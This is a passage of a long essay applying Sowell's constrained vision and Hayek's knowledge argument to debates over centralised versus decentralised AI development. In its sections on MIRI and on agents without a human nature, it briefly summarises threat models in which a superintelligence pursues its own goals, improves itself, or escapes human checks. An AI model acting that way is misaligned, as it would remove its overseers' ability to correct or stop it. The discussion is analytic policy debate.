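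Distrust of central authority evidently does not depend on a low view of human nature. Deutsch reaches roughly Andreessen's conclusion without believing in permanent human limits, while Hobbes believed in them and reached the opposite conclusion. A reviewer of Sowell's book for FEE, a free-market foundation, saw the same thing in the anarchist economist Murray Rothbard, who suggested imagining a stateless society already established everywhere and then asking whether we like it. The reviewer thought this resembled Godwin's way of reasoning.

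Premise 1 would be safer if it said only that anyone who decides may be wrong, and often cannot tell where. Deutsch and Burke could both accept that. It would also still hold if AI succeeds. Andreessen expects intelligent machines to expand human abilities with "no upper bound", which is hard to reconcile with permanent limits, but cleverer people with cleverer machines will still make mistakes. Ball adds that their activities will grow more varied as their abilities do, so a central authority would have more to keep up with. However, the weaker premise gives less support to a general rule against central control, because people can learn from a mistake only if it leaves them able to act on the lesson.

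### The case for caution

Burke and Smith distrusted sweeping reforms because they doubted that anyone could foresee the results. A new technology can change a society as much as any reform. Compact's *On AI, Bernie Is the Last Conservative* defines conservatism as preferring the devil you know, and describes AI as the ultimate devil you don't. It repeats Burke's warning not "rashly to engage in perilous adventures" and remarks that the politician who has proposed a pause is a socialist, Bernie Sanders. Compact's *Conservatives Must Resist AI Accelerationism* also cites Oakeshott in support of caution about AI, whereas Ball had quoted him against the planners. Both uses are fair, since Oakeshott was wary of both planning and novelty.

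Competition can work like Burke's step-by-step reform when the steps are small and their effects appear quickly. It works less well if a new model arrives every few months and its effects on schools or jobs take years to appear. Littlejohn, in *Society is Not Software*, reports that technology people often describe waiting for a problem to appear and then responding to it as "epistemic humility", and think of this as a kind of Burkean conservatism. He thinks they have misunderstood the word "conservative" and treat every social problem as a bug to patch. Burke also believed in learning from experience, but he expected the person who proposed a change to justify it first, whereas releasing a product to find its faults makes the change before it has been justified.

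The constrained vision also gives a reason to worry that AI may displace the unwritten knowledge Hayek valued, which people pick up through practice, usually from someone older. In The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, a conservative essayist asks why anyone would develop a skill once mastery depends only on processing power. A society could lose a craft this way without anyone deciding to give it up, and might notice only when the machines failed. Sowell's own complaint about AI also concerns damage to something inherited. The Hoover Institution's *Thomas Sowell Warns of AI Frauds* (2026) recounts that fraudsters had used AI to imitate his voice and attribute to him opinions he had never expressed, some of them the opposite of his own. He feared that such fakes would undermine the idea of truth, and with it free societies' peaceful means of settling their differences. His fear is a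 reason to want protection from fraud, but it doesn't determine who should provide it.

Finally, there may be no chance to correct a mistake. The American Mind's *A Conservative Approach to AGI* warns that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or surpasses people at any task, might immediately begin to improve itself. The only guardrails would then be those that people had already built. Anyone who believes this has a reason, even within the constrained vision, not to rely on trial and error.

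The New Atlantis essay makes a moral claim that goes beyond Sowell's constrained vision. Its "constrained vision of personhood" holds that a good life involves a finite body, a family, a place, and work that has dignity. The essayist describes chasing an investor down a hallway to ask which small businesses AI was going to create. The investor named AI replacements for call centres, and the essayist thought of a single mother who would lose her job to one. Sowell's visions concern cause and effect, so someone who agrees with him about human limits might still accept the lost jobs in exchange for cheaper services. Opposing those losses requires a moral premise that Sowell does not supply.

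None of these arguments for caution supports central control. A licensing agency with power over all AI would be as untested as the technology, and premise 1 applies to its staff too. A consistent follower of Burke would be suspicious of both and would ask which would be harder to undo if it proved a mistake. He would probably favour small steps and narrow rules that are easy to repeal, and dislike both a race to build superhuman machines and a world authority hastily created to prevent it.

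### Lab leaders as planners

AI executives promise, or threaten, a different society, whereas industrialists have usually promised better products. Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* collects the executives' forecasts of a "permanent underclass" and their warnings of extinction, and observes that Andrew Carnegie never promised to bring on the apocalypse. Anyone who tries to remake the world according to an explicit theory of what is good for humanity resembles the decision-makers Sowell distrusted, whether they run a ministry or a company.

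Compact's article on classical liberalism turns this into a charge of inconsistency. Many people in the industry have adopted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which the first project to build a superintelligence might establish. If the race leads to a singleton, governments that leave the companies alone are permitting what classical liberals fear most. Ball had already admitted that he felt this difficulty, describing himself as partly a conservative and therefore sceptical of "top-down projects to remake the world, including projects with a libertarian bent".

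The charge is only partly fair, because grand intentions don't give anyone power. A chief executive who wants to reorganise civilisation still has to sell subscriptions to customers who can go elsewhere. He becomes a central authority in Sowell's sense when other people can no longer refuse him. That might happen if one company got so far ahead that rivals and governments could not restrain it, and Andreessen's argument would then be a reason to stop the company. Ball replied that he does not expect a singleton, and that the Industrial Revolution is a better precedent. It remade the world in ways nobody could have predicted, and much of it was imposed on people. He thinks it turned out for the better, but he grants that a reasonable person at the time could have opposed it.

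If AI follows that pattern, it will not be a top-down project, since nobody will have chosen the result. This answers the objection that AI development is centrally planned, but not the objection that it is rash. One great upheaval that ended well after several generations is also weak evidence that another will.

### Problem solvers and supermen

Andreessen's manifesto is hard to reconcile with the constrained vision he claims to hold. He calls AI "a universal problem solver" and believes that more technology can solve any material problem. *The False Promise of the Techno-Optimist*, in The American Mind, sums up his message as technology being the solution to every problem. Sowell's constrained thinkers expect trade-offs, but Andreessen sees no conflict between profits and social welfare, and no inherent conflict between economic growth and the natural environment.

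Andreessen has a possible defence. Sowell's constraints are limits of human character and understanding, so believing in unlimited electricity doesn't commit him to believing in unlimited virtue. He also accepts that there are trade-offs, conceding that machines take some choices away from people but arguing that abundance more than makes up for it. A constrained thinker would weigh the loss against the gain in the same way, whether or not Andreessen is right about the balance.

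Andreessen counts the deaths that slower AI development would cause, but not those that faster development might cause. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asks about the lives that AI could just as theoretically end. The omission affects the argument because Premise 3 requires the harm from errors under competition to be tolerable, and almost any harm will seem tolerable if AI is going to solve everything. Sowell saw the same danger in revolutionaries' hopes of a solution.

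In the section headed "Becoming Technological Supermen", Andreessen explains that by "deliberately and systematically transforming ourselves" he means technical education, practical skills and working in teams. The phrase is odd from someone who takes people as they are, but Burke could hardly have objected to those aims. Other passages are harder to reconcile with the constrained vision. Andreessen adapts a passage from the Italian Futurist manifesto of 1909, in which technology must assault the forces of the unknown and make them bow to man. He also praises "leaps into the unknown" and lists "blind deference to tradition" as an enemy. He once described his investing as "funding imperial, will-to-power people", according to The Conversation's *A new Silicon Valley manifesto reveals the bleak, dangerous philosophy*, and Smith would have wanted to know what held such people in check.

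In the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism*, the reviewer welcomes Andreessen's manifesto as a rallying cry but finds "a clear tension" between the passages that draw on Sowell and those that resemble what the political scientist James C. Scott called high modernism, an overconfident belief in mastering nature, including human nature. The reviewer considers this an avoidable mistake, but it may be more than that. Andreessen also defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", whereas Hayek valued markets because they did not need anyone to propel them towards a goal.

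So Andreessen takes a constrained view of markets and a largely unconstrained view of technology. Postrel's word "dynamist" suits him better than either of Sowell's terms, and he counts her among his patron saints too. The four premises do not require him to be consistent. Someone could drop his claims about supermen and a universal problem solver and keep the argument, but would then have to show that the harms of competition are tolerable without assuming unlimited benefits.

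### Designing minds and designing treaties

Safety advocates are often divided in a similar way. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares Andreessen's manifesto with MIRI's *The Problem* on the future each describes, the interests each serves and the room each leaves for human choice. MIRI expects a superintelligence to pursue its own goals, gather resources and push humanity aside, deliberately or as a side effect. In MIRI's view, engineers cannot reliably specify what they want from a mind and then build one that wants it. Sowell's constrained thinkers have the same doubts about people who try to design a society.

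MIRI calls for governments to coordinate internationally to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, and for a way to switch development off. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, discussed the idea at length in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). Rival states would have to agree on a treaty, monitor one another and refrain from cheating, perhaps for decades. If engineers are too fallible to design a mind, diplomats may also be too fallible to design such a treaty.

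MIRI can reasonably reply that designing a treaty to forbid something is much less demanding than designing a mind that must behave well in every situation. The treaty need not rely on goodwill if each government fears extinction out of self-interest and can see what the others are building. Very few suppliers make advanced chips, so monitoring them is more plausible than monitoring, say, computer code. A person can also recommend a treaty he thinks unlikely to succeed if he thinks the alternative is worse. A constrained thinker should be willing to hear these arguments because they concern incentives and verification, but they do not show that the authority in charge of the off switch would use it well.

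Andreessen's hopes and fears are the reverse of MIRI's. He is confident that engineers will build machines that serve people but has no confidence in officials who would supervise them. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined only one text for each camp, so their comparison cannot show how common either combination is. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who knows the safety community well, describes a faith in top-down control in many parts of that community, though not all. Her examples include the long-unquestioned assumption that fewer leading AI projects would be better, the 2023 campaign to license the training of frontier models, and plans for "victory" in which a single project builds AGI and then decides what to do next. She also reports that safety advocates are increasingly worried about concentrated power.

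### Agents without a human nature

Sowell's theory describes human beings, and some of the agents in this dispute may not be human. Competition disciplines Smith's merchant because he needs customers, can be in only one place, fears ruin, and is not vastly stronger or cleverer than his neighbours. None of this might be true of an AI system that runs as a million copies and can do the work of both the merchant and his customers. If so, centuries of experience with human sellers would be a poor guide to its conduct.

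The constrained vision's claim that human knowledge is limited applies to AI better than its claim that human virtue is limited. Even a very intelligent machine does not know what a shopkeeper has noticed this morning unless someone tells it or it can observe the shop. But its motives come from training, and they might be better than ours, worse, or just strange. People have to study the systems to find out which, because they can't work it out from a theory of human selfishness.

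The constrained thinker's habits may still be useful here. The framers of the American Constitution did not need to predict whether a particular president would be wicked, because their checks limited the damage he could do. The same caution would mean giving AI systems limited powers, having others check their work and not assuming they are benevolent. But the framers' checks worked because legislators and judges could understand what a president was doing and stop him. People might not be able to understand or stop a system much more capable than themselves.

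Andreessen avoids this difficulty by assuming that humans will stay in control of AI. He writes that "all the machines work for us" and that we "will always be the masters of technology". If he is right, AI is a tool, the only agents to worry about are the people who use it, and Sowell's vision applies to them as it always has. If he is wrong, premise 4 is harder to defend, because the competitors in every earlier case of beneficial competition were human. Toner points out that an inventive economy run by machines while people looked on powerless would not be what defenders of an open future had in mind.

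### What a label can prove

Andreessen thinks his critics suffer from resentment and have been captured by "zombie ideas", while they call him a utopian. Even if both diagnoses are correct, we would still not know whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon, or whether a regulator would notice in time. If a vision is only a hunch about causes, we still have to test someone's hunch after identifying it.

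Toner makes this point about her own community. She agrees that some of its proposals are rigid and controlling, and considers that a good reason to reject them, but not a reason to doubt the problems they were meant to solve. Conversely, a treaty may be badly needed but unworkable.

Labelling an argument constrained or unconstrained can help a reader find its unexamined premises. In *Thomas Sowell's A Conflict of Visions*, Caplan complains that people on both sides forgive the drawbacks of institutions they already favour and exaggerate the defects of those they oppose. In arguments about AI, some people do this when they describe a company's accident as an unavoidable part of discovery but an official's delay as proof that government cannot work. Others do it just as much when they take the accident as proof that markets have failed but the first breach of a treaty as a reason for a stronger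 one.

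## The argument from dispersed knowledge

Premise 2 of the case for decentralised AI is that central control goes wrong because the people in charge are limited. This has to apply even to clever and honest planners, since a government could replace foolish or corrupt officials with better ones. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) gave a reason why clever and honest planners would also do badly. He was writing mainly against Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, economists who thought a planning board could set prices and production targets for a whole economy.

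People now apply Hayek's article to two disputes about AI. One is whether any authority could know enough to direct how AI develops. The other is whether advanced AI could give planners of the whole economy the knowledge that Hayek said they lacked. The answers may differ, since AI might become very good at planning railways even if no ministry knows which AI research to fund.

### Hayek's argument

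Hayek argued that nobody knows every resource, technique and preference in a society, or ever could, because this knowledge is scattered among many people in pieces that are incomplete and often contradict one another. If one person did know all of it, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic, and economists had already worked out the conditions that a solution must satisfy.

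Hayek did not object to planning as such, since everyone who runs a farm or a shop plans. The dispute was over whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should plan for themselves, and he thought the answer depended on which arrangement makes fuller use of what people know. He expected experts to lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine or surplus stock that could cover a shortage. His example is a shipper who makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper can do this without a theory of shipping, but has to know which vessels have room that week.

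Such knowledge goes out of date quickly. Hayek held that economic problems arise only because things change. If nothing changed, a planner could gather the facts once and draw up a plan to last for years. The knowledge also gets lost on the way to the centre. To compile statistics, a clerk has to group together items that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide.

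But the man on the spot knows little about the rest of the economy. Hayek's answer was the price system, which he explained with tin. Suppose a source of tin fails, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. In either case tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive, so people use less of those too, while others look for new supplies. Hardly any of them know why tin became scarce, and they don't need to. Hayek compared prices to a system of telecommunications that passes on only the essential information. He claimed only that people move in the right direction, not that they adjust perfectly, and he added that prices pass on information less well when they are rigid.

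Hayek's complaint was that nobody has the right numbers to put into the planner's equations, so a computer that solved them faster would not have answered him. The notebook entry *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness* separates three claims that are often confused, and more computing power addresses only the second: planners cannot gather the knowledge, they could not compute with it if they had it, and people cannot put some of it into words.

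*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a central planner with two kinds of market in a simulated economy of 150 sectors. The planner did better than both markets in all fifteen simulated worlds. In the ten main ones, its average loss, on an index that combines shortages, inequality, pollution and other harms, was about 0.10, against 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for one with extra arbitrage and hedging. But the planner had direct access to the table showing what each industry needs from the others, which the firms in the market did not use. Hayek said that to give the planner the facts in advance is "to assume the problem away". In one typical world, 40.7% of sectors had no firm, and nobody in any of the worlds could invent a product. Fernández Salguero acknowledges that the design favours the planner and that the result does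 not establish that planning is better.

### What an AI authority would need to know

A national authority that decided which AI systems developers build, and for what purposes, would need to know where AI is useful. This often depends on details of a job that only the people doing it have noticed. A hospital pharmacist might know that one badly designed form causes most of the errors on her ward. If she buys a tool that fixes the problem and keeps paying for it, developers learn that there is demand without hearing about the form. Prices convey this kind of demand well, but they reflect only what people can pay for. The East African farmers with diseased cassava and the Māori broadcaster know from local experience what they need, but that knowledge has little effect on what a market provides.

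The authority would also need to know which research is promising. The price of chips shows how scarce computing is, and the price of a start-up's shares shows what investors expect it to earn, but neither shows whether an idea will work. A panel of experts could have the scientific part of the relevant knowledge, but the rest consists of hunches that researchers formed from failed experiments they never published. Experts also disagree about unproven ideas, and Hayek noted that relying on experts only moves the difficulty to choosing the experts. Independent laboratories can at least act on different guesses.

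Knowledge of harms is also local. A teacher may notice that her pupils have stopped learning to write long before any survey finds it. Dissatisfied customers can alert a seller to a problem by switching to another, but many victims are not customers. A man whose voice a fraudster imitates has bought nothing from the company that made the software, so his loss, which economists call an externality, does not affect the software's price. Neither the company nor a distant regulator is likely to know about him until he complains, and courts, journalists and complaint lines are better than prices for finding out about such harms.

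Hayek's opponents wanted to direct an entire economy, whereas an AI authority would direct one industry and could still look up the market price of electricity, chips and engineers. Davidson (2024) argues in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* that central planning inside a company is workable only when outside markets generate prices. A national AI project, like a very large company, would know what its inputs cost, which Soviet planners did not. It would have much more trouble finding out what its products were worth, especially if its users had no alternative.

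An authority that only forbids certain things needs even less knowledge. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, officials need access to the model and some skilled testers, but they don't need to know what a pharmacist wants. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies Hayek's argument to legislators and observes that people feel an urge to control a problem when it seems new and the facts are uncertain. This is a good reason to be wary of a broad statute about everything AI might do, but a weaker objection to a test for one specified ability.

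Even a narrow veto does harm, and knowledge of that harm is dispersed. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, its officials could study the suspected flaw but had no way of knowing what every customer had been using the model for. Officials in this position will tend to underestimate the harm a delay does, even if they understand the model's danger well.

### Dangers without a price

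The main objection to relying on prices is that they carry very little information about catastrophes that have not happened yet. The price of tin rises because buyers are already competing for it. Prices can also reflect expectations, as when insurers charge for the risk of hurricanes, but insurers have records of earlier hurricanes, and there are no records of AI disasters that killed millions of people.

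Owners and traders also have weak reasons to find out. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so other people bear any damage beyond that. Traders would gain nothing from a correct bet on human extinction, because they would not survive to collect.

*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) examines what happens to share prices when investors cannot buy adequate insurance against being displaced by AI. In its analysis, this gap in the market inflates the value of AI companies. The risk of extinction partly offsets this, because the futures in which AI produces enormous growth are also those in which it is most dangerous. The gap can also distort decisions about developing AI, and some calls to slow down may come from investors who cannot protect themselves against the downside. If this is right, high AI share prices are poor evidence that buyers think AI is safe, since some may be buying the shares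 as protection against displacement.

However, the lack of a price does not mean that officials have the missing knowledge. Anyone who wants central control on these grounds has to show that the authority would know more than the market. That is plausible for some dangers. Virologists know which steps in making a pathogen are difficult, and security agencies know things about attackers that they will never publish. This knowledge is already concentrated in a few places, and much of it is the scientific kind that Hayek was willing to leave to experts. But everyone is more or less guessing about whether a future AI system would turn against its makers. An authority would start out guessing too, though it might still be worth having if it could pay for research that no customer will buy.

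The knowledge problem is a strong reason not to let one authority decide what AI is for, but it gives little reason to object when that authority tests for a few specified dangers. Most proposals fall between these two, and Hayek's argument counts more heavily against them the more they require an authority to weigh benefits as well as dangers.

### Could AI do the planner's job?

The hope that computers could make central planning work is older than modern AI. In 1962 the cyberneticist Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to run the Soviet economy, and Lange later described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. The Soviet authorities rejected Glushkov's network as too expensive. AI has now revived this hope. In September 2026 APG's *AI and the upside-down world* discussed a column in which Martin Sandbu of the *Financial Times* asked whether AI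 undermines the best argument against a planned economy.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, express this idea mathematically. They expect that AI able to do all the cognitive work people do would favour central control for two reasons. It can turn knowledge that used to stay in someone's head into data that others can copy, and it lets a central office process far more information before each decision.

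Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, as in a chain with two cafés. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then divide the proceeds by a rule called the Shapley value, which pays each of them what they would add on average if the three joined the business in random order. Half the time a manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what she could produce alone, because the managers cannot team up without headquarters. One time in six she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager, and one time in three she arrives last. Ownership matters because people work harder when they will receive more of the gain.

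Two numbers decide the result. The first, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together, perhaps by combining their deliveries. The second, α, is the fraction of her effort's value that she could realise alone if she owned her café. Take the value of a bit more effort from a manager, working with headquarters and one café, as one unit. If headquarters owns both cafés, she can produce nothing alone, but her effort is worth λ when she joins headquarters, so these two cases give her an incentive of λ/6. If she owns her café, they give her 1/6 + α/2. The case where she arrives last is the same either way. Managers therefore have stronger incentives under central ownership when

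λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has at least as much incentive to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this inequality holds, and may do so even when it doesn't.

To include Hayek's point, suppose that a café is useless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, and that she cannot hand that knowledge over. Headquarters and one manager then gain nothing from having the second café without the person who knows how to run it. λ drops out of the calculation, and the manager's incentive under central ownership falls to 1/6. Local ownership is better however large λ would have been, as long as she can produce something alone.

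With λ = 2.5 and α = 0.4, for example, the manager's incentive looks like this, leaving out the part that does not depend on who owns the cafés:

| | Headquarters owns both cafés | Each manager owns her café |
|---|---|---|
| Her knowledge cannot be transferred | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 | 1/6 + 0.2 ≈ 0.37 |
| AI makes her knowledge transferable | 2.5/6 ≈ 0.42 | 1/6 + 0.2 ≈ 0.37 |

AI moves the chain from the upper row to the lower one, and headquarters becomes the better owner although the cafés are the same.

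The second channel concerns larger chains. With *N* similar cafés, of which headquarters can process information about only *K*, the condition for central ownership becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Better AI raises *K*, the number of cafés headquarters can keep track of. For ten cafés and the same λ and α, the right-hand side is about 2.98 if *K* is five and about 2.48 if *K* is six. Since λ is 2.5, the condition holds when *K* is six but not when it is five.

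### From a café chain to an economy

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find early signs of all three in American retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give away samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite, and central managers chose what each store stocked. The four largest firms' share of retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

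This is decent evidence that information technology can move decisions to the centre of a firm, but weaker evidence about planning an economy. Walmart plans its shelves, but it buys from suppliers who can refuse its terms and sells to shoppers who can go elsewhere. The model also measures only total output, so it leaves out the manager's independence and what headquarters might do with its power. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, his published comment on the chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb says he has "quibbles" with the leap from a model of the firm to conclusions about Hayek and socialism, though the gap is larger than that word suggests.

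Goldfarb also argues that AI could move knowledge in the opposite direction. In many franchises the local routines are written in a manual, while the unwritten skill in marketing and supply lies at headquarters. A café owner with a good AI system could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. In the model this would raise α. If α goes from 0.4 to 0.6 in the two-café example, the threshold rises from 2.2 to 2.8, so a λ of 2.5 no longer meets it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also move out from headquarters, but expect central ownership to keep its advantage where coordination matters a lot. The mathematics does not determine which effect is larger, because that depends on who gets good AI and how much it costs them.

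They also concede that local decisions may do better in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty. AI development is in such a period now, so even if their theory is right about cafés, it gives little support to central direction of AI research.

### Knowledge that comes from exchange

Alex Chalmers argued against planning by AI in *AI won't fix central planning*, published by the Cosmos Institute in March 2026. His example is a bank manager listening to a businessman who wants more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, his rhythm of speech and how he behaved last time, but she could not list these cues if asked. Chalmers admits that people used to say the same about driving, and that cars now drive themselves. He replies that driving is mostly seeing and moving, whereas the bank manager has to interpret another person's intentions. Somebody also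 has to decide what goes into the training data, which may omit cues such as the handshake.

This part of Chalmers's argument is fragile. *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational*, a short note that mostly sides with Hayek, concedes that tacit knowledge may be a "god of the gaps", shrinking each time a machine learns another skill. One reader who replied to the Cosmos Institute pointed out that predictions of what AI will be bad at have fared poorly over the past decade. The bank manager also notices some things and misses others. An AI system could be worse than she is at judging borrowers, but his argument requires it to stay worse, and a list of cues that are hard to record does not show that it will.

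The Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* contrasts *taxis*, a designed order, with *cosmos*, the undesigned kind that Sowell illustrated with language. It argues that decentralised systems are better at creating knowledge, protecting it from suppression, using it where it is held and building institutions around it. It calls central planning "epistemologically impossible" for a human or an AI, because the necessary knowledge exists only in local practice. But it also suggests that AI agents taking part in markets could absorb our tacit knowledge. If they can, some of that knowledge could presumably reach a planner too, and "impossible" is too strong.

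Chalmers has a better argument, which is that some knowledge does not exist until people act. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and people discovered they wanted one. A planner with perfect records of everyone's preferences in 1978 would not have found a preference for the Walkman among them. An AI system cannot look up the result of a trial that nobody has run, however much data it collects.

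The Walkman example is awkward for a defender of decentralisation, because Morita headed a hierarchy and overruled almost everyone in it. But he was spending Sony's money, customers could refuse to buy, and a rival who disagreed with him could try something else. A planner could copy some of this by running experiments. To copy all of it, he would have to let people risk their own resources on things he thought foolish, which would bring back most of the market. An AI system that became extremely good at predicting people might need fewer trials, but it would still need some, especially for things as unfamiliar as the Walkman was.

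AI will also change the economy the planner is trying to understand. An essay from the University at Buffalo observes that as AI systems become buyers and sellers, a planning AI would have to predict what all the others will do. Better technology would therefore make the planner more capable but also make its task harder. AI agents may cause problems for markets too. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) explains that when AI agents shop for people, their errors do little harm to prices if each buyer is small and the errors are independent and average out. Hayek's shipper and estate agent made their mistakes independently, but a million customers using the same model may all make the same mistake. If many agents share a bias towards one marketplace, or a third party manipulates them, prices may stop combining what people know.

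No one has shown that AI makes a fully planned economy workable, and the argument about trials gives a good reason to doubt it. The claim that AI will leave the balance between central and decentralised control unchanged is hardly better supported. Another of the Cosmos Institute's readers noted that Chalmers's arguments rule out total planning but are compatible with a society much more centralised than today's. That seems right, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model predicts roughly the same for work in which the products are familiar and coordination matters more than invention.

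### AI companies as collectors of knowledge

The planner in such a society need not be a government. In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu called the case for AI socialism a superficial critique of Hayek. He wrote that even if an AI could do all the market's calculations, whoever controlled it would have alarming power. His example was Stalin, who had enough information when he starved Ukraine and used it to seize as much grain as he could.

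Acemoglu thought AI posed a deeper challenge to Hayek's assumption that markets keep information decentralised. Google and Microsoft led AI development, and their business was to gather information in one place. He could easily imagine much of humanity getting its information from a single model. A café owner who asks a chatbot how much milk to order, for example, may be giving its maker information that, in Hayek's account, would never have left the shop. Acemoglu concluded that decentralisation is still desirable but that preserving it may require regulation.

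His picture of two dominant companies is out of date. Several laboratories now compete at the frontier, and anyone can download models that trail the best by a few months. His point about information still holds in a weaker form. Competing models trained on similar data can share blind spots, and a few companies can each learn a lot about millions of businesses without any having a monopoly. But learning about a business is different from running it. The café owner can ignore the company's advice, and as long as she can, she still makes the decision.

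Hayek described a "halfway house" between central planning and competition, in which organised industries do the planning. He called it monopoly and said that few people like it when they see it. He thought of competition as the way to use many people's knowledge, so an argument from dispersed knowledge cannot defend a company that has escaped competition. The argument does affect which remedy makes sense. A regulator who wants to choose the right AI products for cafés needs knowledge that, according to Hayek, the regulator cannot have. The regulator needs to know much less to write a rule that lets a café owner take her records to a rival service, because she will decide whether the rival is better.

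## The argument from discovery, and the historical record

Hayek's 1945 argument is about facts that somebody already knows, such as which steamer has room this week. A second argument for decentralised development is that no one knows in advance which designs for a new technology will work. The way to find out is to let many people try, each at their own risk, and to let the failed ventures close. A central authority with a single plan makes only one attempt, and if it chooses badly, the consequences may last for years.

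In his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek (2002) pointed out that it would be absurd to hold an examination or award a poetry prize if we already knew who would win. Competition is useful only where its results are unpredictable, and it works by disappointing people. A firm learns that it has made the wrong thing when its customers buy something else. Others then have to copy the successful firm even if they don't want to, which Hayek thought was a main reason why people dislike competing. If the majority can stop the few from experimenting, nobody discovers better ways of doing things.

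Hayek admitted that nobody can test the theory in the cases where it matters, because when we don't know what there was to find, we can't measure how much of it competition found. We can only check whether societies that use competition discover more than others do, and he thought history clearly showed that they do. He also wanted people to compare markets with achievable alternatives rather than with perfection. That is fair, but the same standard should apply to public programmes.

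The lecture is mostly about goods and prices. Hayek explicitly set aside competition's role in advancing technology, and he distinguished markets, which find particular and temporary facts, from science, which looks for general and lasting ones. Witt (2013) notes in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* that market liberals credit competition with both using scattered knowledge and creating new knowledge. AI development needs both. Developers have to find out whether hospitals will pay for a tool, which is a market fact, and whether a training method works, which is closer to a scientific one. Scientists have long settled questions of the second kind through independent attempts, without selling anything. The discovery argument therefore favours many attempts, which can come from markets but also from universities, charities or a government that pays rival teams.

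### How many attempts are really independent

Suppose *n* laboratories each try a different design, each design has a probability *p* of working, and the result of one says nothing about the others. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If *p* is 10%, one laboratory has a 10% chance, five together have 41%, ten have 65% and twenty have 88%.

The gain shrinks when rivals copy one another. If seven of ten laboratories adopt the same design and the other three each try their own, they test only four designs between them. The gain also shrinks when rivals share an assumption. Suppose all ten designs depend on one idea that has an even chance of being right, and each has a 20% chance of working if it is. Each design still has a 10% chance of working, but all ten fail if the idea is wrong.

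| What ten laboratories do | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Try ten independent designs | 65% |
| Try ten designs that share one doubtful assumption | 45% |
| Seven copy one design, three try others | 34% |
| All copy one design | 10% |

In the second row, even a thousand laboratories could not raise the chance above 50%.

Spreading money thinly can also reduce the chance of success. If one laboratory with the whole budget would have a 50% chance, and ten laboratories with a tenth of the budget each would have a 5% chance, the ten together would have only about a 40% chance of at least one success. The formula applies whoever pays for the attempts, so a central authority could fund ten designs itself. But the same committee would choose all ten, so an idea it thought foolish would never be tried, whereas an inventor with ten possible backers needs to persuade only one. The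 committee would also have to close nine projects it had chosen, which is harder than letting nine independent projects run out of money.

The same arithmetic applies to accidents. If each of ten laboratories has a 1% chance of an accident that harms everyone, the chance of at least one such accident is nearly 10%.

### Thierer's case against government control

In June 2026 Senator Sanders was proposing that the government own half of the big AI companies, and Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed taking shares in some of them. Adam Thierer argues against both ideas in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls markets a discovery process and argues that a government with a stake in the companies would decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions those firms develop. He expects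 firms to compete for officials' favour, newcomers to find it harder to enter, and the industry to become a regulated monopoly. He also expects the United States to lose ground to foreign rivals, and officials to pressure companies over their models' output.

His best evidence comes from airlines. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with the companies it regulates. President Carter later put him in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled routes and fares, and Kahn decided that the only effective remedy was to abolish it. Federal regulators admitted no new major carrier between 1938 and 1978. This is strong evidence about licences to enter a market, because an agency that must approve every newcomer may approve none, but it is weaker evidence about research, because airlines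 already knew how to fly and the board was deciding which of them could serve which routes.

Thierer's other main example is the internet, where entrepreneurs could experiment without permission. But regulators sometimes helped to create that freedom. According to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition*, the Federal Communications Commission took more than 100 actions after Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to open chokepoints that threatened competition, many of which established companies controlled. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell* adds that the internet's openness first helped start-ups and later let a handful of platforms dominate search, social media and mobile operating systems. Thierer's argument is much stronger against rules that screen newcomers, which usually reduce the number of experiments, than against rules that restrain incumbents, which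 can increase it.

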